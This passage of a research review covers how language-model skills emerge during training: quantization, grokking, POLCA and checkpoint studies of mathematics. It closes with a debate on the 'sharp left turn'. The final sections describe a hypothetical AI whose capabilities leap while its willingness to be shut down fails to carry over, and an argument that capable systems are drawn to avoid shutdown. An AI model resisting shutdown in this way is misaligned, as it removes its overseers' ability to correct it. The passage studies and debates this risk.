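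In every model, predictions first came to follow word frequency, then shifted towards sequences of up to five words, and then changed more slowly. When the influence of frequency peaked, the three simple quantities explained 86–98% of the variation in the models' predictions. Michaelov and colleagues also trained a transformer and two other kinds of language model, with six seeds each, on the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of any two of the 18 models had a correlation of at least 0.93.

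Even here, larger Pythia models generally entered each phase earlier than smaller ones, while in a pair of GPT-2 models the larger one entered later. The 18 new models each had 73 checkpoints over 4,000 steps, close enough together to follow the phases well. The measure is a log probability, so it has no pass/fail threshold that could create a jump. But because it is averaged over many words, it can't show a jump in any one of them.

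Studies of narrower abilities show how checkpoint spacing and metrics can limit such comparisons. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that Pythia models began to prefer correct word forms, such as "I love books" over "I love book", within the first 100 million tokens, or about 50 steps. The change is visible because Pythia has closely spaced checkpoints at the very start of training. The public checkpoints of OLMo 3, which the study also tested, begin too late to show it. The models' internal representations of words settled much later, after 100 billion tokens. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues measured this by similarity to the final checkpoint, a measure that must reach its maximum at the end of training whatever the model has learned.

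A metric can also miss changes in a model. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained simple classifiers to read moral distinctions from the internal signals of a one-billion-weight model. The classifiers could tell "betrayed" from "greeted" by step 1,000, the first checkpoint after the start. They could not make distinctions that depend on the rest of the sentence, such as between lying to protect someone and lying to humiliate them, until about step 5,000. Accuracy on the word-level test reached about 95% by step 4,000 and stayed flat for the remaining 32,000 steps, so it could not show later changes.

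### How random timing and a stable order fit together

The findings of Baherwani and colleagues and those of Liu and colleagues are compatible, despite appearing to conflict, because they concern variation on different scales. Liu's tasks range from copying, which models learn within the first few checkpoints, to problems that some models never solve. Suppose that the typical learning times of many tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 billion to 1,000 billion tokens, and that chance makes each task up to five times earlier or later in each run, independently of the others. A task typically learned after 50 billion tokens could then be learned anywhere between 10 and 250 billion. The correlation between the logarithms of the learning times in two such runs would still be about 0.82, close to the average that Liu and colleagues found.

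In this example, tasks of similar difficulty often swap places by chance, but an easy task seldom swaps with a very hard one. Differences in difficulty are enough to produce a stable order. When one skill does depend on another, as the grammar transition in BERT depended on attention, the order would hold even if the waiting time for each skill were random.

Averaging over many examples also hides the variation between seeds. The seed has a large influence on the single prompts that Baherwani and colleagues tracked, but its influence is almost invisible in Michaelov and colleagues' averages over tens of thousands of words. Most of Liu's tasks fall in between, with 10 to 200 questions each. This averaging is also part of why the total loss stays smooth. Liu's widely spaced checkpoints hide more of the variation, because two runs that learn a task 5,000 Pythia steps apart may appear to learn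 it at the same checkpoint.

The example shows that the two findings are compatible, but it doesn't show that chance shifts learning times by a factor of five. Testing several seeds of the same model on Liu's tasks would measure the shift directly. Checkpoints for ten runs of the 410-million-weight Pythia model are public, although a model that small would never learn many of the harder tasks.

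## How many abrupt steps make a smooth loss curve

A language model's total loss is an average over every token in its training text, so learning one skill lowers it only by that skill's average benefit across all tokens. The loss on single tokens can therefore jump, as it does in the Pythia models, while the total loss falls smoothly. We can add up such jumps to see how many it takes to produce a smooth curve.

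### Adding up the steps

Suppose a network has many modes to learn, and the kth mode has strength k^(−κ). For κ = 1, the strengths are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. In the mode equation, the time needed to learn a mode is roughly inversely proportional to its strength, so in suitable units the network learns the kth mode at about time k^κ. Until then, that mode adds k^(−2κ), the square of its strength, to the squared error.

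If each mode arrives in a single instant, the loss at time t is the sum of k^(−2κ) over the modes that are still missing, which are those with k above t^(1/κ). Replacing the sum with an integral gives

loss ≈ t^(−(2κ − 1)/κ) / (2κ − 1)

for any κ above ½. For κ = 1, this is simply 1/t.

| Time, and mode arriving (κ = 1) | Loss just before | Loss just after | Share of the loss removed | Wait for the next mode, as a share of elapsed time |
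|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.645 | 0.645 | 61% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.645 | 0.395 | 39% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1052 | 0.0952 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.01005 | 0.00995 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.0010005 | 0.0009995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The first few steps form a clear staircase. The hundredth step removes 1% of the remaining loss and the next one follows almost at once, so a plot would show a smooth curve. With a smaller κ, the steps blur together sooner. For κ = 0.6, the nth step removes only about 0.2/n of the remaining loss, and training ten times longer divides the loss by 2.2.

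Real modes also take time to rise, which blurs the steps further. If each mode starts at one millionth, then under the mode equation the third mode takes 6.6 units of time to rise, but the fourth reaches half strength only 5.8 units after the third, so their rises overlap. When the hundredth mode is half learned, more than fifty modes are partway through their rise.

The curve is smooth only because the strengths are spread out, since modes of equal strength arrive together.

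### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that language models learn in many abrupt steps that add up to a smooth loss curve. In each step, the network learns a "quantum", an indivisible piece of knowledge or skill such as a fact or an algorithm. The model assumes that a network has either learned a quantum or not, that it learns the most useful quanta first, and that the share of tokens the kth quantum helps predict follows a power law, proportional to k^(−(α + 1)). The simplest version also assumes that the quanta are independent and that each token depends on at most one of them. If the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency, the part of the loss that training can remove falls with training time t as t^(−α/(α + 1)).

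If the kth step removes an amount of loss proportional to k^(−a) and arrives at a time proportional to k^b, the remaining loss falls as t^(−(a − 1)/b). For linear modes, a is 2κ and b is κ, while for quanta both are α + 1. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the quantization model with a "Domino" model, in which a network learns skills strictly one after another at a steady pace, so b is 1 instead of α + 1. For α = 0.4, the exponent is 0.29 for quanta and 0.4 for dominoes. The Domino model also predicts that loss falls with model size at the same rate as with training time. The paper describes this as closer to published results but does not claim that the model fully describes them.

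Michaud and colleagues first tested their idea on artificial data. The network had to learn 500 subtasks, each of which was to decide whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. Some subtasks were much more common than others, following a power law with α = 0.4. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the average loss fell smoothly, roughly as the theory predicts. This shows that the mechanism can work on data built to have the right structure.

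The evidence is weaker for language models. Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. The loss on some tokens fell sharply at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. They suggest this is because most tokens depend on many quanta. They had only one model of each size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

They also grouped 10,000 tokens by how similarly each one's loss would change the weights, reasoning that tokens that rely on the same skill should produce similar changes. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. If the groups are quanta, their sizes should fall with rank as a power law. The rate at which loss fell with model size implied an exponent of −1.08, and the groups gave about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. Even with the minimum uncertainty, α could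 be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44. In the model, making a network ten times larger would then remove between 9% and 64% of the reducible loss, so the agreement is not a demanding test. Michaud and colleagues say their "riskiest assumption" is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

### Power laws from sharp transitions

Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) later proved that a shallow network can learn in this way. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* studies a two-layer network learning a target made of many separate features, where the kth feature has strength k^(−β). Each neuron's overlap with its feature grows abruptly, as it does for the quadratic units described earlier. Ren and colleagues proved that the network learns the kth feature in a short window around a time proportional to k^β, and that the total loss falls as t^(−(2β − 1)/β), matching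 the sum above. The proof requires random, uncorrelated inputs, features at right angles to one another and far fewer features than inputs. In a simulation with 1,024 features, the separate drops merged into a smooth power law towards the end of the curve.

*Neural Quadratic Forms* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that one kind of quadratic model approximates ordinary neurons, convolutional kernels and attention heads when the weights are small. If the data also meet certain conditions, the features switch on one after another, as modes do in linear networks. With infinitely many features whose strengths and learning speeds follow power laws, the loss follows the general formula above.

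In their experiments, a network produced the predicted curve when its input was already separated into waves whose strengths were chosen to follow a power law. The curve of an ordinary network given the raw input did not follow a power law. Ziyin and colleagues point out that their theory assumes power-law strengths and doesn't explain why real data would have them.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured this smoothing directly. They trained a network on 64 subtasks similar to those of Michaud and colleagues, some more common than others. The loss on each subtask dropped abruptly at a different time, but the drop in the weighted average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the drop in a typical subtask.

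Minniti and colleagues also dropped the assumption that skills are independent, which Liu and colleagues had identified as a gap in the quantization model. In the new theory, the time needed to learn a skill is its difficulty, given what the network has already learned, divided by how often the data require it. In one experiment, each of 32 tasks combined a part of its own with a part shared by all of them. The loss on one task dropped when the network learned the task's own part, levelled off, and dropped again when the network learned the shared part. Minniti and colleagues have not tested the theory on natural language, and they say it is unclear how far it extends to complex skills that may develop gradually.

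### Gradual learning gives the same curve

A smooth power law doesn't require any abrupt steps. If each component in the κ = 1 example, where the kth contributes 1/k² to the loss, instead decays as e^(−t/k) from the start of training, with no plateau, the total loss is again about 1/t. A network with a single layer of weights can learn like this. At time 10, the total is 0.100, while the staircase version drops from 0.105 to 0.095. At time 100, the two versions differ by only about 0.5%.

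*A Solvable Model of Adaptive Learning Rate Rescaling* (2026) derives a power law from such gradually shrinking modes, and *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) does much the same for features that each follow a linear equation. Ren and colleagues also note that one of their formulas has the same exponent as earlier results for linear models, despite a different mechanism. So the shape of the total loss curve can't show whether its parts fall abruptly.

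A jump on a single token is direct evidence of an abrupt change if it persists across metrics. But a smooth curve for one token is as ambiguous as a smooth total loss curve, because predicting the token may depend on many skills learned at different times. This ambiguity makes the quantization hypothesis hard to refute, since any gradual curve can be explained as the sum of enough small steps.

### POLCA

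Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, try to separate the skills behind a single token. Their method, POLCA, splits the loss by direction of movement in the space of weights as well as by example:

1. At regular intervals during training, it finds the direction in which the loss curves most steeply, leaving out directions it has already chosen. It later discards any direction along which the network's movement raised the average loss, since the weights there may only have been oscillating.
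2. For each example and each direction, it estimates how much of the change in the example's loss came from movement along that direction. The estimate is mainly the slope of the loss in that direction times the distance moved. Adding up these changes over time gives a separate curve for each pair.
3. For each direction, it groups the examples whose curves have similar shapes. One example can belong to different groups in different directions, so it can reveal more than one skill.

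The first test used a three-layer transformer with about 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. The researchers knew that the task involves carrying, as when 7 + 5 adds one to the tens. Grouping the output digits by their ordinary loss curves separated them by position but not by whether they involved a carry. In the best group, 51% of the digits involved a carry, which is little better than chance because nearly half of all sums carry into the tens or the hundreds. With POLCA, 97% of the digits in the best group involved a carry, and that group included about 74% of the carries that POLCA had assigned to any group.

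The total loss had levelled off by about step 1,000. Kangaslahti and colleagues counted a group as having a hidden breakthrough if its curve accelerated most after that point. By this measure, 35.5% of the POLCA groups had one, compared with 3.1% of the groups based on random directions and none of those based on ordinary loss, so the choice of directions matters. But even a gradual curve has a point where it accelerates most, and the definition sets no minimum size or speed for the change. The percentages show that the loss along some directions kept changing after the total had flattened, but they don't measure how abrupt the changes were.

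The second test used a transformer with about 40 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. Filtering left 26 of 30 directions, and 22 of these had at least one group that the researchers could describe with one or two parts of speech. One group contained places where the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Several groups had sudden changes along one direction while their ordinary loss stayed smooth. Unlike the arithmetic test, this one had no known set of skills to check the groups against, and the researchers refined the labels by hand.

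A curve for one direction also isn't the loss of any actual network. A drop along one direction can coincide with a rise along another, leaving the model's predictions almost unchanged. POLCA is therefore good evidence that smooth curves can hide structure, as the carrying result shows, but weaker evidence that the model's abilities change abruptly. It also needs frequent checkpoints and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute. Kangaslahti and colleagues have used it only on small models.

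### How large a skill must be to show

Whether a skill is visible in the total loss depends on how fast the rest of the loss is falling. Suppose the reducible loss falls as t^(−γ), and a skill develops while training time grows by some percentage. We call the skill visible if it at least doubles the fall in the loss over that period. The table gives the share of the reducible loss a skill must remove to be visible.

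| Growth in training time while the skill develops | Loss falling as t^(−0.3) | Loss falling as 1/t |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 9% |
| 100% | 19% | 50% |

In the staircase example, if each step took 10% of the elapsed time, only the first ten would be visible by this standard. More would be visible if the steps were faster.

Suppose a language model's reducible loss is 1 nat per token and falls as t^(−0.3), and a skill takes 10% of the elapsed time to develop. To show in the total loss, the skill must lower the average by about 0.028. Raising the probability of the correct token from 2% to 98% lowers the loss on that token by 3.9, so a skill that does this would have to help with about one token in 140. The formation of induction heads is visible in the total loss because copying earlier text helps with a great many tokens.

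A skill that lowers the loss by 4 on one token in 10,000 would lower the average loss by only 0.0004. A training step in Pythia uses about 2 million tokens. If the loss typically varies by about 3 from token to token, chance would shift the average for one step by about 0.002, five times the effect of the skill. Averaging over many steps reduces this noise, but the steady fall in the rest of the loss would still hide the change.

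The loss is therefore a poor indicator that a model has learned a rare skill, however useful that skill might be to users. In the quantization model, rarity also delays learning, so a skill used to predict one token in 10,000 takes 100 times as long to learn as one used to predict one token in 100. Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could forecast new abilities by estimating how often they are needed to predict the training text. The theory of Minniti and colleagues implies that such a forecast would also need to account for each skill's difficulty and which other skills the network has already learned.

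## General solutions and reasoning skills in training runs

A network can bring its training loss close to zero by memorising the answers, without learning a general rule. Some small networks do learn a rule that works for every case, but only much later, when the training loss can barely fall any further. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. It is a useful comparison for a reasoning core because researchers have worked out which general procedure the network learns for one arithmetic task.

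### Addition on a circle

Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022, in two-layer transformers learning small algorithmic tasks. These networks often became accurate on new examples long after they had mastered the training examples. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, using all of them in every update. The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about step 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%.

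The finished network adds numbers by rotation, much as a clock adds hours. It places the number a at the angle 2πka/113 on a circle, where k is a whole number called the frequency, and then works in three steps:

1. The first table of weights turns a and b into the sines and cosines of their angles.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these into the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b, using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and its counterpart for sines.
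3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum.

A single frequency would leave the network prone to mistakes. With k = 14, for example, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up cosines at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is off by 8 scores 1.4.

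Nanda and colleagues read this procedure from the weights and tested it by removing parts of the computation. When they deleted the five frequencies from the network's output, performance fell to chance. When they deleted everything except those frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest of the computation was slightly harmful. These results are strong evidence that the network had one general procedure for the whole task.

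### Why accuracy jumps when the circuit grows gradually

Nanda and colleagues used two measurements to follow the procedure through training. The first keeps only the five frequencies in the output, which shows how well the circuit works by itself. The second removes only those frequencies and measures the loss on the training pairs, which shows how well the network can still do with memorised answers alone.

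| Phase | Steps | Loss of the circuit alone | Training loss without the circuit | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | starts to fall | rises | high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

The circuit grows for 8,000 steps with no visible effect on new pairs. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), summarising this work, explains that the memorised solution adds noise that hides the circuit's effect on the network's answers until cleanup.

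The effect can be sharp. Suppose the circuit raises the correct answer's score by 3, while the memorised solution adds random noise to the scores of all 113 answers. If the noise has a typical size of 3, the correct answer scores highest for about 8% of new pairs. If the noise shrinks to 0.75, this rises to about 91%, even though the circuit is no stronger.

Cleanup depends on weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. The circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation requires, so weight decay favours the circuit once both fit the training pairs. With less weight decay, the networks took much longer to grok, and with no weight decay or similar pressure they never did. With enough training data, the delay disappeared, and the losses on training pairs and new pairs dropped sharply together. Cleanup simplifies a network that already fits its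 training data, much like the stages of falling LLC in small transformers.

The cleanup took 4,600 steps, about half as long as all the training before it, so checkpoints saved every 500 steps would have caught it partway. However, the network would have done poorly on an accuracy test at step 9,000, although its circuit for adding was already in place. The two measurements would have given earlier warning only if the five frequencies were already known, and Nanda and colleagues took those from the finished network. They also had no way to predict when the jump in accuracy would come.

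Even for this task, it is unclear when two networks have learned the same procedure. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which small transformers settled on three to eight frequencies, while networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as the modulus, or 56 for addition modulo 113. Changing the training settings could also produce a different circuit. The paper argues that a single abstract algorithm underlies these different solutions. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the frequencies to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights favour the parts of the network that eventually dominate.

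### Shared structure and narrower tasks

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) asked in *A Percolation Model of Emergence* whether learning something general could make several narrower skills improve at once. Their transformers received fresh data at every step, whereas grokking networks see the same training examples thousands of times. The researchers therefore argue that a memorising phase is unlikely to explain the sudden learning in their experiments.

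The network was trained on an invented language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally among 10 classes. A grammar determined the order of the parts of speech, and further rules determined which words could appear together, so that a man could walk but a telephone could not. The network spent 80% of its training on writing valid sentences, 10% on unscrambling sentences and 10% on building a sentence from given words.

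The network began to write grammatical sentences within about 100 steps. Around step 1,000, when its grammar first reached its best level, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together. Its accuracy on these combinations rose from almost zero to perfect, and the loss on all three tasks dropped. Unscrambling and sentence building improved suddenly soon afterwards, mostly on sentences that required only the grammar and the verb rules.

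The network was much slower to learn which descriptions fit which entities. Its accuracy stayed near 10%, the level expected from guessing among 10 classes, until about step 10,000, then rose in proportion to the logarithm of training time, to 30–35%. A network that had only memorised its training pairs would have reached about 15%, or at most 20%, so this one must have inferred some pairs that never appeared in training.

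Lubana and colleagues explain the inference with percolation theory, which studies when scattered links join into one large network. Here, an entity and a property are linked if a training sentence has combined them. If training has shown that men walk, that men are stoic and that lawyers walk, a chain of links connects "lawyer" to "stoic", even if no sentence has combined the two. A few links form only small, separate clusters. Beyond a threshold of about √(E × K) links, where E is the number of entities and K the number of properties, one large cluster forms. Each class has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, so the threshold is about 400 of the 162,000 possible links.

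In this theory the cluster starts small and grows in proportion to how far the links exceed the threshold, so the network's accuracy curve should bend at the threshold rather than jump.

The theory also predicts that the time of the bend grows in proportion to √K, where K is the number of properties, so four times as many properties should double it. The experiments matched this for the descriptive rules. But the ability to unscramble descriptive sentences appeared at a time proportional to K^1.5, so four times as many properties would make it take eight times as long. With twice as many entities, the exponent rose to nearly 2. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for these larger exponents, so their theory predicts when the general structure appears but not when a skill that uses it does.

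Of the experiments in this section, this one comes closest to showing a general ability that improves many skills together, but parts of that ability emerged at different times. The researchers inferred the ability from the network's output and did not identify a procedure in its weights. Because they designed the language so that all the tasks would share a grammar, the experiment can't show whether natural reasoning tasks share anything similar.

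### From shortcuts to a rule in language models

In pretraining, a general rule can replace cruder ones without a long memorising phase. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. A model can answer by choosing the name that appeared more often in its training data, by always choosing the name in a particular position, or by comparing the two areas. At each checkpoint, they measured which of these strategies best predicted the model's answers.

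They first trained networks with 163 million weights on ordinary text mixed with different amounts of correct comparisons. In every mixture, the networks began by favouring frequent names, a habit that peaked at step 200 and faded by step 1,000. What came next depended on the mixture:

| Share of comparison sentences in the training data | After the frequency habit |
|---|---|
| 0% or 0.01% | position habit for the rest of training |
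| 0.1% | position habit, then correct comparison from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | correct comparison within the first 1,000 steps |

The OLMo-2 models, which were trained only on ordinary text, went through the same phases. The 32-billion-weight model began to compare areas correctly after about 400 billion tokens, and the 13-billion-weight model after about a trillion. The 1-billion and 7-billion-weight models still relied on position when the main phase of pretraining ended.

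The correct rule didn't fully displace the old habit of choosing the more frequent name. Late in training, the small networks were still more accurate when the more frequent name was also the correct answer, whereas the cleanup in modular addition was complete. The evidence for the rule comes from patterns in the answers, which can show that a model's choices follow the true areas but not how it arrives at them. The rule covers only comparisons between two quantities.

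### Mathematics over the course of pretraining

In *From Next-Token to Mathematics*, Mishra, Poesia and colleagues (2024) generated new problems for 44 school mathematics skills from the Common Core, a US curriculum. They found that language models learn the skills in an order that correlates with the order in which schools teach them, even though the training data come in random order. In a Pythia model with 12 billion weights, the best skill at step 28,000 was adding and subtracting within 5. By step 57,000, first-grade word problems were also among its best skills, and around the middle of training the model became proficient at evaluating powers, a sixth-grade skill. By the end, it had reached 30% accuracy on only 7 of the 44 skills.

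This staggered order agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that multistep arithmetic comes late in the sequence of skills. Ai2, the research institute that develops the Olmo models used in some of the tests, also concludes in *Watching an LLM learn math skills* (2025) that many mathematical abilities do not appear all at once.

The finished models' scores are also evidence that no single procedure produced most of the correct answers. If one had, a model that was good at one skill should usually have been good at the others. Gemma 7B and phi-2 had almost the same overall accuracy, 62% and 63%, but Gemma solved 94% of the multi-digit multiplication problems and 19% of the fraction comparisons, while phi-2 solved 22% and 90%. One model was better than the other at every skill in only 23% of all pairs of models.

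Mishra and colleagues found the same unevenness within a single model when they asked follow-up questions. Phi-2 multiplied two fractions correctly 57% of the time, but when it was then asked to multiply the result by a third fraction, it got both questions right only 8% of the time. It tended to start again with all three numerators and denominators instead of using its previous answer. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, improved some mathematical skills and harmed others.

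### Fifty-four checkpoints of one model

Testing more checkpoints shows more clearly how quickly reasoning scores rise. The technical report *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a model with 7 billion weights, which its developers tested at 54 checkpoints between 0.04 and 4.19 trillion tokens. The table shows the model's accuracy, in percent, at the four checkpoints they report in detail.

| Test | First | Second | Third | Last |
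|---|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 11.5 | 38.6 | 57.1 | 59.1 |
| Word problems with altered names and numbers (GSM-Symbolic) | 1.2 | 25.6 | 49.2 | 64.0 |
| Harder mathematics (Minerva Math) | 6.8 | 20.4 | 32.8 | 38.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 13.7 | 28.3 | 36.5 | 43.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 26.4 | 48.3 | 56.9 | 59.5 |

The mathematics scores rose over trillions of tokens, alongside the scores for programming and general knowledge. If the model had suddenly acquired a core reasoning ability that it used for all mathematics, the scores should have shown this more clearly, for example with three mathematics scores jumping together while general knowledge kept rising at its usual pace.

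The 54 checkpoints may be too far apart to show brief transitions. If they were evenly spaced, they would be 78 billion tokens apart, about thirty times the length of the window in which induction heads formed in the models that Olsson and colleagues studied. The test sets are also small. GSM-Symbolic had only 50 problems, and a model that can solve half of all such problems could easily score anywhere from 36% to 64% on a set of that size, so minor bumps in its curve mean little. The developers also changed the training data after the first 0.99 trillion tokens, adding more code and mathematics as well as a set of reasoning examples, and this change alone could have raised the scores.

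A larger change came afterwards, during 600 billion tokens of "mid-training" on data richer in reasoning, instructions and records of AI agents at work. To track progress, the developers briefly fine-tuned copies of the model at several milestones and tested them. Between the start and end of mid-training, accuracy rose from 36% to 74% on a set of mathematics problems, from 43% to 74% on programming, from 44% to 73% on general knowledge, and from 30% to 73% on following instructions.

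A simpler explanation for this broad improvement than the arrival of a general ability is that the developers chose the data to improve these abilities. Instruction following also improved more than mathematics did. The final copy received three rounds of fine-tuning and the earlier copies received two, so part of the rise may come from the test procedure. *ZGCM-1* reports higher scores, but its developers did not look for a learned procedure that could explain them.

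### Training on formal derivations first

If reasoning had a general component that other skills could use, training on pure reasoning might help a network learn those skills faster. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) generated proofs from 247 rules of logic, such as the rule that "if P then Q" and "P" imply Q. They first trained a transformer with 254 million weights to predict the next step of these proofs, using about 2.5 billion tokens. They then replaced its vocabulary, kept the rest of its weights and trained it on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text.

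For comparison, they trained one network on web text alone, one first on matching brackets, and one first on simple algorithms such as sorting. They tested all four on 17 tasks from Liu and colleagues, including changing word forms and answering questions about a passage.

| Starting material | Final accuracy on the 17 tasks | Relative fall in accuracy after removing 40% of weights |
|---|---|---|
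| Formal derivations | 87.4% | 14.4% |
| Bracket languages | 80.3% | 22.0% |
| None | 77.3% | 24.7% |
| Simple algorithms | 76.8% | 31.6% |

The network trained first on derivations reached 80% accuracy with 36 billion fewer tokens of web text than the network with no preliminary training. The network trained first on algorithms did no better than the one with no preliminary training, so the benefit depends on the kind of preliminary training. Training on derivations also concentrated the network's internal signals in fewer directions.

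Perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about each next token, ended at 11.07 with derivations and 11.18 without preparation, so the loss differed by only 0.01. The bracket-trained network ended with the same perplexity as the derivation-trained one, although its accuracy was 7 points lower.

These results suggest that something learned from formal logic carries over to language, but Cheng and colleagues did not identify what it was. The tasks were mostly about language and did not test whether the network reasoned better after fine-tuning. Each starting material also had only one full training run. When a language model acquires a skill varies widely between random seeds, so part of the 36-billion-token advantage could be due to chance. Repeating all four runs with several seeds would show how much.

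### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A general ability might appear after pretraining, since developers usually continue training the model. *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Mathematical Reasoning?* examines fine-tuning on worked solutions. It distinguishes memorising a training solution, which means reproducing its exact steps, from reaching the correct answer. The model's accuracy on training problems before it memorised their solutions was a good predictor of its performance on new problems. In modular addition, by contrast, generalisation came after memorisation.

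In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) compares this with continued next-token prediction. The researchers trained a GPT-2 model from scratch to multiply five-digit numbers and a Llama model with 3 billion weights on school mathematics, using data in which only some solutions included the worked steps. In both experiments, next-token training followed by reinforcement learning gave better results than next-token training alone.

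A model's score can improve because it has learned a new procedure or because it has started to use an old one more often. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) favour the second explanation in *Echo Chamber*, whose subtitle says that reinforcement learning "Amplifies Behaviors Learned in Pretraining".

Amplification alone can make a score jump. Suppose a model works through a problem step by step in one attempt out of a thousand, this method always succeeds, answering directly always fails, and each round of training doubles the odds of the step-by-step method. The model would solve about 11% of the problems after seven rounds and 89% after thirteen. The score would look flat for the first few rounds, even though the model used the method occasionally from the start. To detect amplification, researchers would have to sample the model many times before reinforcement learning and check whether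 the method already appeared.

*EvoLM* (Qi et al., 2025) reports diminishing returns from excessive pretraining and excessive post-training.

AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, is an older example of reinforcement learning that produced many related concepts in a short period. According to a 2021 study by McGrath and others, cited by Nanda and colleagues, it picked up many human chess concepts between steps 10,000 and 30,000, a period twice as long as the training before it. It rediscovered human opening theory between steps 25,000 and 60,000. Concepts that arrive close together may depend on a shared understanding of the game, but they may also be separate skills of similar difficulty.

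## What the stagewise theories predict about a reasoning core

The concepts that AlphaZero learned in a short period were all about chess. The disputed forecast is about a procedure that would be useful in nearly every subject, and about how its arrival would affect a system's good behaviour. Each stagewise theory implies limits on when such a procedure could appear and how suddenly, although none was developed to settle that dispute.

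### The case for a sudden leap

Soares expects some team eventually to train an AI system that masters fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without explicit training for its most skilled feats. To illustrate the danger, Soares imagines a developer whose systems follow instructions, let certain people remove them from a game, and answer moral questions well. Then one system's abilities increase sharply. Its ability to judge situations accurately carries over to the new conditions, but its willingness to let people shut it down does not.

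This is because, as mentioned at the start, training draws a system towards good reasoning but not towards its developers' goals. Soares compares the principles of good reasoning to the laws of arithmetic, which have a simple structure and don't determine what anyone uses them for. Better reasoning may even weaken the good behaviour, because a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown.

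The essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* makes the more definite claim that general intelligence is a binary property. It compares this to Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory, which a set of rules either has or lacks. It describes the core as, among other things, a "heuristics generator" that quickly finds good rules for an unfamiliar situation with little trial and error. It treats the sharp left turn as the most extreme case of grokking.

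According to the essay, the core forms before the visible leap. At first it might control very little, with older special-purpose rules still producing most of the system's behaviour. The leap would come when the core took over, possibly within a few steps of the same training run. This makes the claim hard to test from outside, since a system with a weak core would behave almost like one without a core. Soares similarly acknowledges that people who doubt the left turn now will probably doubt it until it is too late. Soares says a better technical understanding of intelligence could weaken the prediction, as could AI systems passing certain levels of ability without a left turn, though he cannot specify those levels in advance.

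### Doubts about the leap and about the core

Soares's main evidence is that humans leapt ahead of other animals. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, explains that leap without assuming a sudden change in the brain. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but almost all of it is lost when they die, whereas humans pass on some of what they learn through culture. Pope estimates that a brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if culture kept only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learned, it would advance about 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

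Pope argues that AI developers have no comparable untapped capacity, because they already use their computing power on one long training run instead of on millions of short-lived learners. Pope still thinks fast progress is possible if AI systems speed up AI research or collect useful training data for themselves, but expects such gains to be less abrupt than the human leap and limited to what the new data cover.

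Pope's argument removes a piece of evidence for the leap, but it does not rule out a network acquiring a core suddenly. Pope also assumes, without giving measurements, that individual brains improved smoothly. If the left turn is the moment when AI systems start to build on their own discoveries, a training curve might not show it.

Another post, *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, doubts that a core exists. A core would be one method that works efficiently on most real problems. The alternative is an ensemble of narrow methods and something that selects, combines or creates them. The post leans towards the ensemble, mainly because the human brain looks like one. Damage to one region can destroy a person's ability to recognise faces while mostly sparing object recognition, and a much rarer condition does the reverse. Long practice at chess or the piano also produces specialised circuits.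 However, the visual cortex of people born blind takes on tasks such as reading braille, which suggests a flexible learning process underneath. Much of this evidence concerns perception, which evolution has refined for much longer than abstract reasoning.

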